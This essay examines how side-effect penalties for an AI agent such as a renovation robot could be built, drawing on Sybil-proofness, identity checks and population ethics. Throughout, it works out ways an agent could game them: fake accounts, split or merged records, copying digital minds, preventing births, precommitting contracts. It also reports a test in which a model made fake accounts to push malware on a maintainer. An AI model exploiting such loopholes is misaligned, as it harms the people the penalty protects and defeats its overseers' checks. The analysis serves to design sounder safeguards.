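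The main theorem is that no Sybil-proof measure satisfies the transfer principle, even without assuming any of the other three properties. Suppose one person has all the wealth, a total of 1. She can appear as two people with (0.5, 0.5) or as two people with (0.9, 0.1). A Sybil-proof measure must give both lists the same score as the single entry (1). But moving 0.4 from the richer entry to the poorer turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.5), so the transfer principle requires (0.5, 0.5) to score strictly higher. Sybil-proof measures can satisfy only a weak version of the principle, under which a transfer never increases inequality.

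By the same reasoning, any list that adds up to 20 could be one person's 20 split across several names, so a Sybil-proof measure must give it the same score as (20). A measure is therefore Sybil-proof exactly when it depends only on the total.

If population insensitivity is also required, the only measures left are those that give every distribution the same score. One person with 20 could appear as two people with 10 each, so (20) scores the same as (10, 10). By population insensitivity, (10, 10) scores the same as (10). Repeating these steps halves the total to 5, then 2.5, approaching 0, so by continuity every total gets the same score. Requiring scale independence instead has the same effect, because any positive total can be multiplied by some number to give any other.

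### Splitting a loss

The paper is about wealth, not penalties, but its argument also applies to losses because they, like wealth, can't be negative. A penalty is split-proof if it stays the same when one party's loss is spread over several identities. A loss of 8 could appear as 4 and 4 or as 7 and 1, so a split-proof penalty must be the same for both. This holds for any two lists of losses with the same total, so a split-proof penalty can depend only on the total.

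The table applies this to the house. A's two accounts split her loss in the third column, and each reports the whole loss in the last column.

| Penalty | One account with 8 | Two accounts with 4 each | Two accounts with 8 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Per-capita with a fixed denominator of 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Sum of squared losses | 64 | 32 | 128 |
| Largest loss | 8 | 4 | 8 |

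A designer might square the losses to give more weight to concentrated harm. One person who loses 8 then counts for 64, while eight people who lose 1 each count for 8 together. A split-proof penalty can't treat these cases differently, because the eight small losses might all belong to one person. A designer who wants to give extra protection to people with large losses therefore has to know who is behind each account.

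The last column shows that welfare, unlike money, can be counted twice when one person has two accounts. If the software estimates each account's welfare from how well its owner can use the kitchen, both of A's accounts fall from 10 to 2, and the total penalty is 16 for a loss of 8.

A penalty equal to the largest loss doesn't change when duplicates like these are added, but it falls when A's loss is split in two. No useful penalty can stay the same under both changes. If splitting a loss never changes the penalty, the penalty depends only on the total loss. If duplicates don't change it either, the lists (5, 3) and (5, 3, 3) must get the same penalty, and so must totals of 8 and 11. Similar steps show that all positive totals get the same penalty, so the penalty could only indicate whether anyone had lost anything.

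### Who does the splitting?

Under a total penalty, stakeholders can gain protection by reporting a loss more than once. Suppose the robot can do its noisy work outside A's room, where A loses 8, or in the hall, where B and C lose 5 each. The penalties are 8 and 10, so it works outside A's room. If A reports her full loss again from a second account, the penalties become 16 and 10, and the robot moves to the hall, where the actual loss is 10 instead of 8.

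*Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* describes a similar practice on blockchain platforms, some of which attract users by giving every account a reward. People known as airdrop farmers open many accounts to collect it repeatedly. But people can also have good reasons for using several identities. Bitcoin's guidance, for example, recommends a new address for every payment to protect privacy. If the penalty is an average or a sum of squares, a resident whose loss is divided between separate work and private accounts could accidentally weaken her own protection.

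An AI agent has the opposite incentive, to lower the penalty. If the penalty is an average loss, the agent can register empty accounts, which dilute the loss just as real newcomers would. If the penalty is a sum of squared losses, the agent can split A's record into eight accounts with a loss of 1 each, which cuts the penalty from 64 to 8. If the penalty is the fall in total welfare, a single false account with a welfare of 8 offsets A's loss in the total.

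None of these moves lowers a total penalty on losses, because empty accounts add zero and split losses add up to the same amount. The total penalty therefore removes the robot's reason to invent people, but A still has a reason to report twice. A's false report is usually the less serious problem for a side-effect penalty, because it makes the robot too careful about her, whereas the robot's false accounts make it careless about everyone. Too much care for one person can still leave other people worse off, as in the hall example.

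### When the copies are real

Someone who copies a digital mind may create a new stakeholder instead of a false one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software is quick and easy to copy exactly. They leave open whether an exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the same person.

Suppose the robot's work causes a digital mind a loss of 8, and three copies of that mind each suffer the same loss. If the four are separate people, the total loss is 32. If they are one person running four times, the total may be closer to 8. The software has the list (8, 8, 8, 8) in both cases, and it would also have that list if one party had filed the same complaint under four names. A formula that uses only the list gives the same result in all three cases, so the designer has to decide who counts as a separate person before applying it.

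Shulman and Bostrom raise the same difficulty for elections. If people could duplicate themselves, whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" might win. They suggest, among other options, that people who copy themselves should have to share their voting power with the copies. They think such a rule might be fair to digital minds if we would accept it for humans with the same ability.

In a penalty, this would mean giving each of the four copies a weight of a quarter. Their combined loss then counts as 8, so a digital mind can't gain influence by copying itself. But if the robot harms only one copy, her loss of 8 adds just 2 to the penalty, which is far too little if she is a separate person. The AI agent could also exploit the rule if it can make copies itself. It could copy a digital mind three times, which would reduce the original's weight to a quarter, and then harm her for a quarter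 of the usual penalty. To prevent this, the designer would have to reduce weights only for copies that stakeholders choose to make.

The robot could also dilute an average by making copies of an unaffected digital mind, and every entry on the list would be genuine. Counting the copies as one person would prevent this, but then deleting one copy might not count as a death as long as another was still running.

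Shulman and Bostrom also consider what society would do if humans could have a baby every few minutes. It might set quotas, or require parents to put up enough money in advance to meet the child's needs. A similar requirement for copies would make each one costly, much like the fee for an extra vote, and would help provide for the copy. It would have to apply to the AI agent as well as the stakeholders.

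### How cheap are identities?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers gained access to the site's database within minutes. The site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. It didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could have added millions more. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script.

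The figure of 88 is an average, and one person may account for much of it. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said he had told his own AI agent to register a million users. If the 1.5 million includes those users, the rest average about 30 per owner. Many registered agents also did little or nothing. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents, which wrote more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

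Even so, dividing by the number of Moltbook's registered agents instead of the number of their owners would have made a penalty 88 times smaller for the same loss. Nagli's experiment also shows that an AI agent can do the registering once somebody tells it to. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Anthropic's model created fake accounts and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Neither case involved a side-effect penalty, so they show that AI agents can create identities, but not that a penalty would lead them to do so.

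### Identity checks and their costs

The most direct defence is to ask everyone for something like a social security number. Conitzer and Yokoo thought this would doom most internet services, because people worry about identity theft or simply want to stay anonymous. They also review several milder checks:

| Check | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | A puzzle that is easy for people and hard for software | One person can still open several accounts by hand |
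| One-time test | A memory test that confuses anyone who takes it twice | Results with human subjects were too unreliable for practical use |
| Social links | False accounts link to one another but have few links to real users | A real newcomer with few friends can look false |
| Limit per internet address | Each address can register only so many accounts | Many people share an address, so the limit has to be high |

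CAPTCHAs were already a partial defence in 2010, and they depend on tasks that people can do and software can't. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that some AI agents can now operate the same graphical interfaces as human users.

Conitzer and Yokoo add that some of these checks can stop a person from getting a huge number of identities, which may be enough to control spam, but that a few false names can still benefit the person using them in a vote or an auction. A penalty averaged over a small household has the same problem, because the first false resident lowers it more than any later one.

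Checking everybody takes a lot of work. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposed verifying only some identities, so that nobody would have a reason to use a false one. A designer could apply the same idea to penalties through random checks. Suppose a false resident saves the robot 4, an inspector checks one account in ten, and the robot loses the saving and pays a fine whenever the inspector finds a false one. The robot then expects to save 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and to lose a tenth of the fine, so a fine above 36 makes the false account a loss on average. The inspector has to be independent of the robot, and the fine has to rise with the size of the harm that the robot might want to dilute.

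Proof-of-personhood schemes try to establish that each account belongs to a different human without revealing which one. In one type, an issuer checks someone once, for example in person or with a body scan, and gives her a digital personhood credential. Cryptography can then let her prove to a website that she holds one, and stop her from using it there twice, without revealing her name. In principle, this prevents both A's second account and the robot's invented lodgers.

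Requiring credentials wouldn't stop an AI agent from using real people. Pan and colleagues mention that someone can get round a limit by asking a friend to take part on her behalf, and an agent with money could pay strangers to lend it their credentials. The agent could also dilute an average by inviting real people, whose credentials would be valid.

Privacy depends on how well the issuer and the website protect their records. Moltbook kept a table of the human owners behind its agents, which software could use to count people instead of accounts. The security failure that let Wiz count the owners also exposed personal information about more than 17,000 of them. A credential that hides its holder's name from websites reduces this risk, but the issuer may still hold documents or scans that somebody could steal.

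Access to credentials matters even more for a penalty. Some people have no documents, can't reach an issuer or refuse to give a scan, and small children can't apply for themselves. Counting only credential holders would make it harder for one party to appear as many, but it would also make it easier to exclude people, and the robot would receive no penalty for harming anyone excluded.

A designer can avoid most of this by counting every loss, whoever reports it, but dividing the total by the number of people with verified credentials. Invented lodgers would not dilute the penalty, and visitors without credentials would still be protected. False reports of loss could still inflate the penalty and make the software too cautious.

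Credentials for humans don't help count digital minds. Reid and colleagues list identity standards for AI agents among the gaps in current infrastructure. Software could instead count each agent's human owner, which would make 88 Moltbook accounts with the same owner one party. That is reasonable if the agents are only tools, but if each of them had a welfare of its own, the count would leave all 88 out.

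## How can a penalty compare outcomes that contain different people?

The software measures a stakeholder's loss by comparing her welfare in the baseline with her welfare in the outcome. If an action changes who is born, some people have a welfare level in only one of the two.

Suppose a robot is renovating the home of A and B, a couple, and C, B's mother. If the robot did nothing, the couple would soon conceive a daughter, D, and all four people would have a welfare of 10. Instead, the robot strips the walls, and the dust leads the couple to wait a month before trying for a child. A different egg and sperm then meet, so the couple have a different daughter, E, and D never exists. The robot also uses a cheap paint that damages small children's health, which leaves E with a welfare of 4. The adults stay at 10.

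| Group | Who | Welfare in the baseline | Welfare in the outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both | A, B and C | 10 each | 10 each | 0 each |
| Only in the baseline | D | 10 | none | undefined |
| Only in the outcome | E | none | 4 | undefined |

*The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome, 1996) uses the symbol Ω in place of a welfare level when a person does not exist. Ω isn't zero or a very low number, so a difference such as 10 − Ω has no value until someone chooses a rule for it. The penalty depends heavily on that choice.

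| Rule | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Count only people who are in both | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Add up losses, scoring D's absence at zero | 10 − 0 | 10 |
| Fall in total welfare | 40 − 34 | 6 |
| Fall in average welfare | 10 − 8.5 | 1.5 |

The second rule adds nothing for E. If her absence from the baseline also scores zero, she has gained 4, and a sum of losses excludes gains. Total welfare uses the same zeros, but E's gain of 4 offsets part of D's loss of 10.

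### The non-identity problem

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, pointed out that who exists depends on when people conceive. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017) shows why this matters with two examples. Ruth is pregnant, and her child will die at 40 instead of 80 unless she has a painless treatment. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will die at 40, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to 80.

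If Ruth refuses the treatment, her child loses forty years, but Clare's child loses nothing if Clare doesn't wait, because that child could not have been born later and a good life of forty years is worth having. Most people still think Clare should wait. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining why she should, when nobody is worse off if she doesn't.

A penalty that counts only people in both outcomes has the same difficulty, and an AI agent can exploit it. If the robot used the cheap paint without delaying conception, D would be born with a welfare of 4 instead of 10, and the penalty would be 6. If the robot strips the walls first, conception is delayed and a different child is born, so the penalty is 0 even though that child is just as ill.

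Over a long enough period, a plan can change who exists even if it isn't designed to. Parfit imagines a community that chooses a cheap energy policy, which warms the climate and kills many people centuries later. The other policy would have changed when people met and had children, so none of the victims would have existed under it. A penalty that counts only people who exist in both outcomes shrinks gradually as their number falls. If a plan leaves 1,000 people with a welfare of 4 each, and the alternative would have left 1,000 people with 10 each, the penalty is 4,800 when 800 people exist in both outcomes, 1,200 when 200 do, and 0 after enough generations, when no one does. The AI agent therefore has a reason to choose plans whose damage arrives late.

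Scoring absence at zero leads to the opposite mistake. If the robot strips the walls and then uses safe paint, E has a welfare of 10, but the penalty is still 10 because D is missing. Almost any action eventually changes who is born, so this rule would treat a whole future population as lost unless the AI agent did nothing.

Some philosophers, such as David Boonin, accept that choices like Clare's are not wrong. In Parfit's discussion, Boonin agrees that these choices can make things go much worse but compares them to not giving money to save a distant child. Boonin finds it harder to say this about a policy whose toxic waste would kill tens of thousands of people in five hundred years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, he thinks such choices seem wrong because people confuse them with ordinary cases, in which a low quality of life means someone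 has been made worse off. Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse when another option would be worse for nobody and has no other moral flaw. If safe paint costs the household nothing extra, his reply also applies to the robot's choice.

### Narrow and wide views

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Parfit calls this a narrow principle and proposes a wide one, under which an outcome is in one way worse than another if the people in it benefit less than the people in the other would have. This wide principle counts a good life as a benefit to the person who lives it, even though never existing would not have been worse for her. The baseline would have given D a benefit of 10 and the action gives E only 4, so the shortfall under the wide principle is 6.

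Parfit also rejects a weaker narrow principle, which says only that being worse for someone is one way for an outcome to be worse. In one of his cases, there are three possible outcomes, each with two people:

| Outcome | Length of each life | Total years |
|---|---|---|
| First | Mary 70, Kate 50 | 120 |
| Second | Kate 60, Ruth 25 | 85 |
| Third | Ruth 30, Jill 10 | 40 |

Kate is the only person in both the first and second outcomes, and she lives longer in the second. Ruth is the only person in both the second and third, and she lives longer in the third. The narrow principle therefore counts each step down the table as an improvement. A penalty that counted only people in both outcomes would be zero at each step.

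The wide principle is harder to apply when the number of people changes. Suppose the couple had twins with a welfare of 6 each instead of D with 10. The twins would benefit more than D in total, but less individually. Under Parfit's final version of the principle, this outcome is better in one way and worse in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories with several values like this don't yet include an account of how to balance them. A designer therefore can't calculate a penalty from them.

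Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, keeps the comparison between individuals but changes who counts as the same individual. He defines the harm of an option as the sum, over everyone who exists in its outcome, of how far each person falls short of the best welfare she has under any available option. An option under which she doesn't exist counts as 0 for her. On its own, this rule finds no harm in the cheap paint, since 4 is the best E can have. Meacham then pairs people across outcomes:

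1. Nobody has more than one partner in another outcome.
2. People who existed before the choice are paired with themselves.
3. As many of the others as possible are paired.
4. If several pairings are left, the one that gives the least harm applies.

This pairs E with D, so E's best welfare becomes 10 and the harm is 6. Forecasting software might make the same pairing by accident. It can't predict which egg and sperm will meet, so it would probably have a single entry for "the couple's next child", covering both D and E.

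Meacham's rule is a test of which acts are permissible, and using it as a penalty would create two new incentives. It counts only people who exist in the outcome, so if the couple had no child, the penalty would fall from 6 to 0. The robot would therefore have a reason to prevent E's birth. If the couple had E and a second child, F, with a welfare of 10, the fourth condition would pair F with D, and the penalty would again be 0. The robot would therefore also have a reason to bring about F's birth, although E would be no better off.

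### The asymmetry

Many people think we have a strong reason not to create a person who would be miserable, but no reason to create a person because she would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. A penalty that followed it would increase only by the amount that a newcomer's welfare is below zero. A newcomer with welfare −5 would add 5, one with welfare 4 would add nothing, and failing to create a happy person would add nothing.

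One defence, which Broome attributes to the philosopher Jan Narveson, is that we owe the duty to promote people's welfare to those people themselves. A couple who don't have a happy child have therefore failed nobody, but if they have a miserable child, she exists and can complain. Meacham gets both claims from his definition of harm, on which a miserable person is harmed because her welfare is below the 0 she would have had by not existing, while a happy person who never exists isn't in the outcome and so can't be harmed. Other defenders say that welfare has only conditional value, so how well someone's life would go matters if she exists but gives no reason to create her.

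Parfit objects that harms and benefits should work the same way. If a life of suffering can be bad for someone who would not have been better off without it, a happy life can be good for someone who would not have been worse off without it. He accepts that avoiding complaints may matter more than giving people reasons to be grateful, but only as a matter of degree. This is a strong objection to the asymmetry as a theory of value, but a weaker one to a penalty, which only has to discourage harm.

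Another objection, which matters more for a penalty, is that the asymmetry seems to imply that people should stop having children. As Southan explains in *Summary*, an account of a paper by Andreas Mogensen, some future people will be unhappy, which makes things worse, and the happy ones don't make up for it. Mogensen denies that the asymmetry implies this. Under the simple penalty, however, an AI agent that helped bring about 99 lives at 10 and one at −5 would receive a penalty of 5, which it could avoid by preventing all 100 births.

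Meacham suggests calculating harm from each person's expected welfare. A child with a 99% chance of 10 and a 1% chance of −5 has an expected welfare of 9.85, so she adds nothing to the penalty. But the robot could then raise the chance of misery to 60% without being penalized, because her expected welfare would still be positive, at 1. Calculating the shortfall for each possibility and then averaging would penalize that change, but it would also bring back the penalty of 0.05 for each ordinary birth, or 5 for a hundred births.

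The asymmetry doesn't solve the non-identity problem either. Pummer notes in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* that a person-affecting view supports the asymmetry but still faces the problem in cases such as climate policy. E's life is worth living, so the robot's paint adds nothing to the penalty.

### Broome's argument against neutrality

Adding nothing for E relies on the common assumption that creating a person with a decent life is neutral. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) quotes Narveson's version: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Economists also rely on this assumption when they value safer roads by counting the lives saved but not the descendants those people will have.

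Broome argues that neutrality can't mean that the outcomes with and without the extra person are equally good. In an example from his 1996 paper, a couple with a welfare of 1 each can have a child with a welfare of 2, have no child, or have the same child with a welfare of 1.

1. If adding the child at 2 is neutral, the first option is as good as the second.
2. If adding her at 1 is also neutral, the second option is as good as the third.
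3. The first option is then as good as the third.
4. But the first is clearly better than the third, because the child is better off and nobody is worse off.

So adding a person can be neutral in this sense at one level of welfare at most.

Neutrality could instead mean that neither outcome is better and they aren't equal either, as with two careers that are too different to rank. This avoids the contradiction, because two things can each be unrankable against a third while one of them is better than the other. Broome's objection to this reading uses diagrams, but it also works with numbers:

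| World | A | B, C and D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 each | does not exist |
| 2 | 10 | 10 each | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 each | 8 |

World 2 is not worse than World 1, since it only adds E. World 3 is better than World 2, because E gains 4, A loses only 2, and the worst-off person does much better. World 3 therefore can't be worse than World 1. If it were, World 1 would also be better than World 2, which contradicts the first step. But World 3 differs from World 1 only by a loss of 2 for A and the supposedly neutral addition of E, which together ought to make it worse.

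Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can cancel out harms. If a penalty applied only when the outcome was worse than the baseline, the robot could take 2 from A without penalty as long as E was born. Broome expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people and change how many are born. He argues that if population changes are neutral in the greedy sense, global warming is probably not bad, which he considers absurd. He concludes that there is at most one neutral level of welfare, and that adding people above it makes the world better and adding people below it makes the world worse.

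In *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) replies that greediness is acceptable. On his view, two outcomes can't be ranked when it is permissible to prefer either one. That may be a reasonable account of value, but it doesn't help a designer who wants the penalty to count A's loss. Broome allows that the intuition might survive as a claim about responsibility: a couple might do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better.

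### When the groups change

The baseline determines which people are in both outcomes. The table shows the renovation under three baselines. The last row covers only the painting, which happens after the couple have conceived E. It compares the cheap paint with leaving the walls bare, which would give E a welfare of 10.

| Baseline | In both | Only in the baseline | Only in the outcome | Penalty on people in both | Sum of losses, absence at zero | Fall in total welfare | Fall in average welfare |
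|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A, B, C | nobody | E | 0 | 0 | none (a rise of 4) | 1.5 |
| Inaction from the start | A, B, C | D | E | 0 | 10 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Stepwise inaction, at the painting | A, B, C, E | nobody | nobody | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the calculation leaves out D, because she had not been born when the robot began. Under a stepwise inaction baseline, E joins the group of people who exist in both outcomes as soon as the couple conceive her.

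This can make the robot's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose the cheap paint is worth 3 to the robot, β is 1, and the penalty covers only people in both outcomes. Before the couple conceive, the penalty for the whole plan is 0, so the robot plans to use the cheap paint. After they conceive E, the software recomputes the groups. The penalty for the cheap paint becomes 6, even though the paint is no more dangerous to E than before, and the robot switches to safe paint.

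The change of plan is good for E, but a robot that expects the change has a reason to prevent it. The robot could sign a contract for the cheap paint job in advance, with no right to cancel. Signing would be worth up to 3 to the robot and would add no penalty, because E would not yet be in both outcomes.

Broome finds a similar reversal in a theory by the economist Partha Dasgupta, which gives extra weight to people who already exist. Suppose two parents have one child and could have a second. The first option gives the four of them 4, 4, 6 and 1, with the second child last, and the second option gives everyone 4. If the second child has no weight before she exists, the first option has the higher total, 14 to 12. Once she is conceived and counts fully, the second option has the higher total, 16 to 15. Broome thinks it implausible that the parents should pursue the first option until conception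 and the second option afterwards.

Dasgupta avoids the reversal with a two-stage procedure. The first stage compares only options that contain the same people, giving all of them full weight. The second stage compares the winners, using the weights of the people who exist now. For the robot, the first stage would compare cheap paint with safe paint, with E in both outcomes. The cheap paint would lose because its penalty of 6 exceeds its value of 3, so the robot would have no reason to sign the contract.

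But the procedure fails if each option leads to a different child. If the cheap job took a week longer than the safe one, the couple might have E after one and a third daughter, G, after the other. The first stage would then have nothing to compare, so the cheap paint would pass it. Broome suggests grouping options by how many people they contain instead of by who those people are. That would put both paint jobs in the same group, but he says it would also undermine Dasgupta's reason for favouring existing people, which is that they form a community. A designer who only wants a consistent penalty doesn't need that reason, but still has to decide how to compare options with different numbers of people.

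## Which population-ethics formulas could serve as penalties, and what would each reward?

Philosophers and economists have proposed many formulas for comparing outcomes with different numbers of people. Each formula, W, turns a list of welfare levels of any length into one number. A designer can make a penalty from any of them:

penalty = W(baseline) − W(outcome)

A negative penalty rewards the agent. Setting negative penalties to zero doesn't solve much, because a gain elsewhere has already offset some of the harm within W.

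All the formulas below depend only on the list of welfare levels, not on whose they are. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) call this anonymity in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, and point out that it settles the non-identity problem. In the renovation, it no longer matters that D and E are different people.

Anonymity is riskier in a penalty. After the shortcut, the welfare levels in the house are 10, 10, 10 and 2. If the robot gets rid of A and a lodger with a welfare of 10 takes her room, the list is four tens again, so the penalty is zero under every formula. The formulas differ when the robot only removes someone or only adds someone.

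### Total and average welfare

Total welfare protects A from removal, as an earlier table showed, but lets newcomers make up for her loss. The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies Parfit's repugnant conclusion, which says that for any population with excellent lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Population ethicists usually set zero welfare at a life no better or worse than one without any experiences. Four people with a welfare of 10 each have a total of 40, and 401 people with 0.1 each have 40.1, so the robot would earn a small credit for replacing the first group with the second. Some philosophers and economists accept the conclusion, including Ng (1989) in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, but Baker (2024) notes that many still think a theory must avoid it.

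Average welfare avoids it, since 0.1 is far below 10. However, removing A brings the average back to 10 and the penalty to zero. Under the average view, adding a person whose life is not worth living can also count as an improvement. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, two people have welfare levels of 6 and −14, so the average is −4. Adding a third person at −2 raises the average.

### Choosing a critical level

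A critical level is the welfare at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts this number, c, from everyone's welfare before adding up:

W = sum over people of (welfare − c)

When c is zero, this is the total view. A positive c avoids the repugnant conclusion, because adding people with barely good lives lowers W. The table shows the penalty in the house for three critical levels.

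| Critical level | Shortcut only | Shortcut, then A is removed | Shortcut, then a newcomer at 10 joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The first column is the same in every row because c cancels when the number of people stays the same. When A leaves the list, W changes as if her welfare had moved from 2 to c. At a critical level of 3, this looks like a small improvement, and the robot gains if removing her lowers its reward by less than 1. Removing her without injuring her first would also score 7, less than the 8 for injuring her.

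The designer therefore can't fix both problems by adjusting c. Raising c reduces the credit for newcomers but also increases the number of people whose removal counts as an improvement.

Blackorby and colleagues warn against applying these formulas to a single period, because killing people whose lives are worth living can then count as an improvement. They apply W to the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, so someone who is killed has a shorter life but stays on the list. Suppose A has already had 1 of her 10 lifetime units, and the shortcut leaves her only 1 more. If the robot then kills her, her lifetime welfare is 1 instead of 2, and the penalty rises from 8 to 9 at any critical level. Using lifetime welfare therefore removes the reward for killing anyone whose remaining life would be good. It doesn't stop the robot from preventing births or deleting records, and it requires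 the software to estimate welfare over whole lives. In the rest of this section, removing someone means taking her off the software's list.

### The sadistic conclusion

The main objection to a positive critical level, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, is that it implies the sadistic conclusion. In the form Blackorby and colleagues use, this is the claim that any population of people with bad lives is better than some larger population of people with good lives. At a critical level of 3, one lodger with a welfare of −5 lowers W by 8, while nine lodgers with a welfare of 2 each lower it by 9. A robot that had to admit either the one or the nine would therefore admit the one with the bad life.

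Blackorby and colleagues defend positive critical levels anyway. They argue that if some available option has an average welfare above the critical level, the best option will too, so the sadistic comparisons won't affect the choice. This reply is reasonable for someone choosing the option with the highest W, but weaker for an AI agent that trades W against a task, since the agent may settle for an option well below the best and has to compare the bad ones.

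They also describe a restricted version that avoids both conclusions. When average welfare is above c, W is the usual critical-level sum. When the average is above zero but no higher than c, W is the average divided by c, minus 1. When the average is zero or lower, W is total welfare minus 1. Suppose c is 3 and the robot lowers all four residents from 10 to 3. The penalty is 28. If it then lowers them all from 3 to 0, the extra penalty is only 1, although they lose another 12 in total. This mismatch matters for a penalty, which depends on the size of the differences in W, but not for a formula used only to rank outcomes.

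### Splitting and merging

Suppose B, whose welfare is 10, comes to appear in the outcome as two residents with 6 and 4. Her contribution to W was 10 − c and is now

(6 − c) + (4 − c) = 10 − 2c

Splitting one person's welfare over two identities therefore changes W by −c. At a critical level of 3, the penalty rises by 3 although nothing has happened to her. Only a critical level of zero is split-proof, which fits the earlier result that a split-proof rule can depend only on the total. (If B has both accounts in the baseline as well, the extra terms cancel.)

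With a positive c, the robot has a reason to merge records but none to split them. Combining A's and B's accounts into one household account with a welfare of 12 raises W by c. At a critical level of 10, this turns the penalty of 8 into a credit of 2.

### Why the unaffected drop out

Under critical-level formulas, people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the comparison, which is a major advantage for software. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate this with a parent who can either help a disabled child or have a second child. If the parent helps the child, the parent has a wellbeing of 6 and the child 5. If the parent has a second child, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead and so unaffected by the choice.

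If Euclid's welfare was 4, the average is 5 when the parent helps the first child and 4 when there is a second child. If his welfare was −10, the average is 1/3 when the parent helps the first child and 1/2 when there is a second, so having the second child becomes the better option. With a critical level of 2, the family's own score is 7 when the parent helps the first child and 6 when there is a second, and Euclid's life doesn't affect which option scores higher.

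Blackorby and colleagues show that, under some basic conditions, only critical-level rules, including versions that first transform each person's welfare, have this independence. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert had already derived the same family of rules from a related requirement about the dead. With such a rule, the robot's software doesn't need to count everyone outside the house, but it still has to identify everyone the robot might affect.

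### A range of critical levels

It is hard to say exactly how good a life must be before adding it improves the world. In *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) followed a suggestion of Parfit's in studying rules that leave some comparisons open. One such rule, critical-range utilitarianism, uses a range of these thresholds, called critical levels, and counts one outcome as better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga show in *The structure of critical sets* that, under plausible conditions, the set of critical levels must be an unbroken interval.

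Critical-range views can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion, as Tarsney and Thomas (2024) note in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. But these views can't rank some outcomes against each other, and an AI agent's penalty has to be a number.

Suppose the levels range from 0 to 10. The penalty for the shortcut is 8 at every level. If A is then removed, the penalty is between 0 and 10, depending on the level. If the designer penalizes only outcomes that are worse at every level, removing her eliminates the penalty, which is the greedy neutrality Broome objected to.

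The designer could instead use the highest penalty in the range. Removing A then carries a penalty of 10, which comes from the critical level of 0. Adding a newcomer at 10 leaves the penalty at 8, which now comes from the critical level of 10. In effect, this penalty measures people who disappear against the bottom of the range and people who arrive against the top, which no single critical level can do.

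This formula is the most promising penalty, but it has two serious faults. A lodger with a welfare of 4 adds 6 to the penalty even if her life is good and she harms nobody, so the robot has a reason to keep her out. And if the robot replaces A with a newcomer whose welfare is 10, the number of people stays the same, so c cancels out whatever its value and the penalty is zero.

### Variable-value views

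The philosopher Thomas Hurka looked for a compromise between the total and the average. On the variable-value views he proposed in 1983, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) explain in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, extra people matter a lot when there are few and less when there are many. Ng discusses a version called Theory X′:

W = g(n) × average welfare

Here n is the number of people, and g rises with n. The formula avoids the repugnant conclusion only if g stays below some limit. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, g is 1, 2 and 2.6 for one, two and three people, and 3 for any larger number.

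In the house example, W starts at 3 × 10 = 30 and falls to 24 after the shortcut, a penalty of 6. Removing A leaves three people at 10, so W is 26 and the penalty is 4. The critical level for three people at 10 is about 4.7, so if the shortcut had left A at 6, removing her would have raised the penalty instead.

That protection disappears in a larger house. Once g stops rising, the critical level is the average, so the robot gains by removing anyone worse off than the average of the others. Blackorby and colleagues object that someone has to decide which population sizes count as small and which as large, and they doubt anyone can do so without considering how many people the solar system or the universe could support. A designer could more easily choose these sizes for a house, but the robot's incentives would then change when a fifth person moved in.

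Bossert and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about very large populations, a broad class of variable-value rules that avoid the repugnant conclusion leads to the sadistic conclusion.

### Discounting by rank

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, were concerned with climate policies that change how many people will live. They give the most weight to the worst-off person and steadily less to each person above her:

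W = sum over ranks r of qʳ × (u(welfare of the person at rank r) − u(c))

Rank 1 is the worst-off person, q is a number between 0 and 1, and u is an increasing function that can give extra priority to people with low welfare. The weights shrink so quickly that adding any number of people at the same welfare has a limited effect, which is how the formula avoids both the repugnant conclusion and a strong version of the sadistic one. The formula approaches the critical-level sum as q approaches 1, and a rule that gives absolute priority to the worst off as q approaches 0. Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, present it as a compromise between letting one worst-off person decide everything and letting a large number of better-off people do so.

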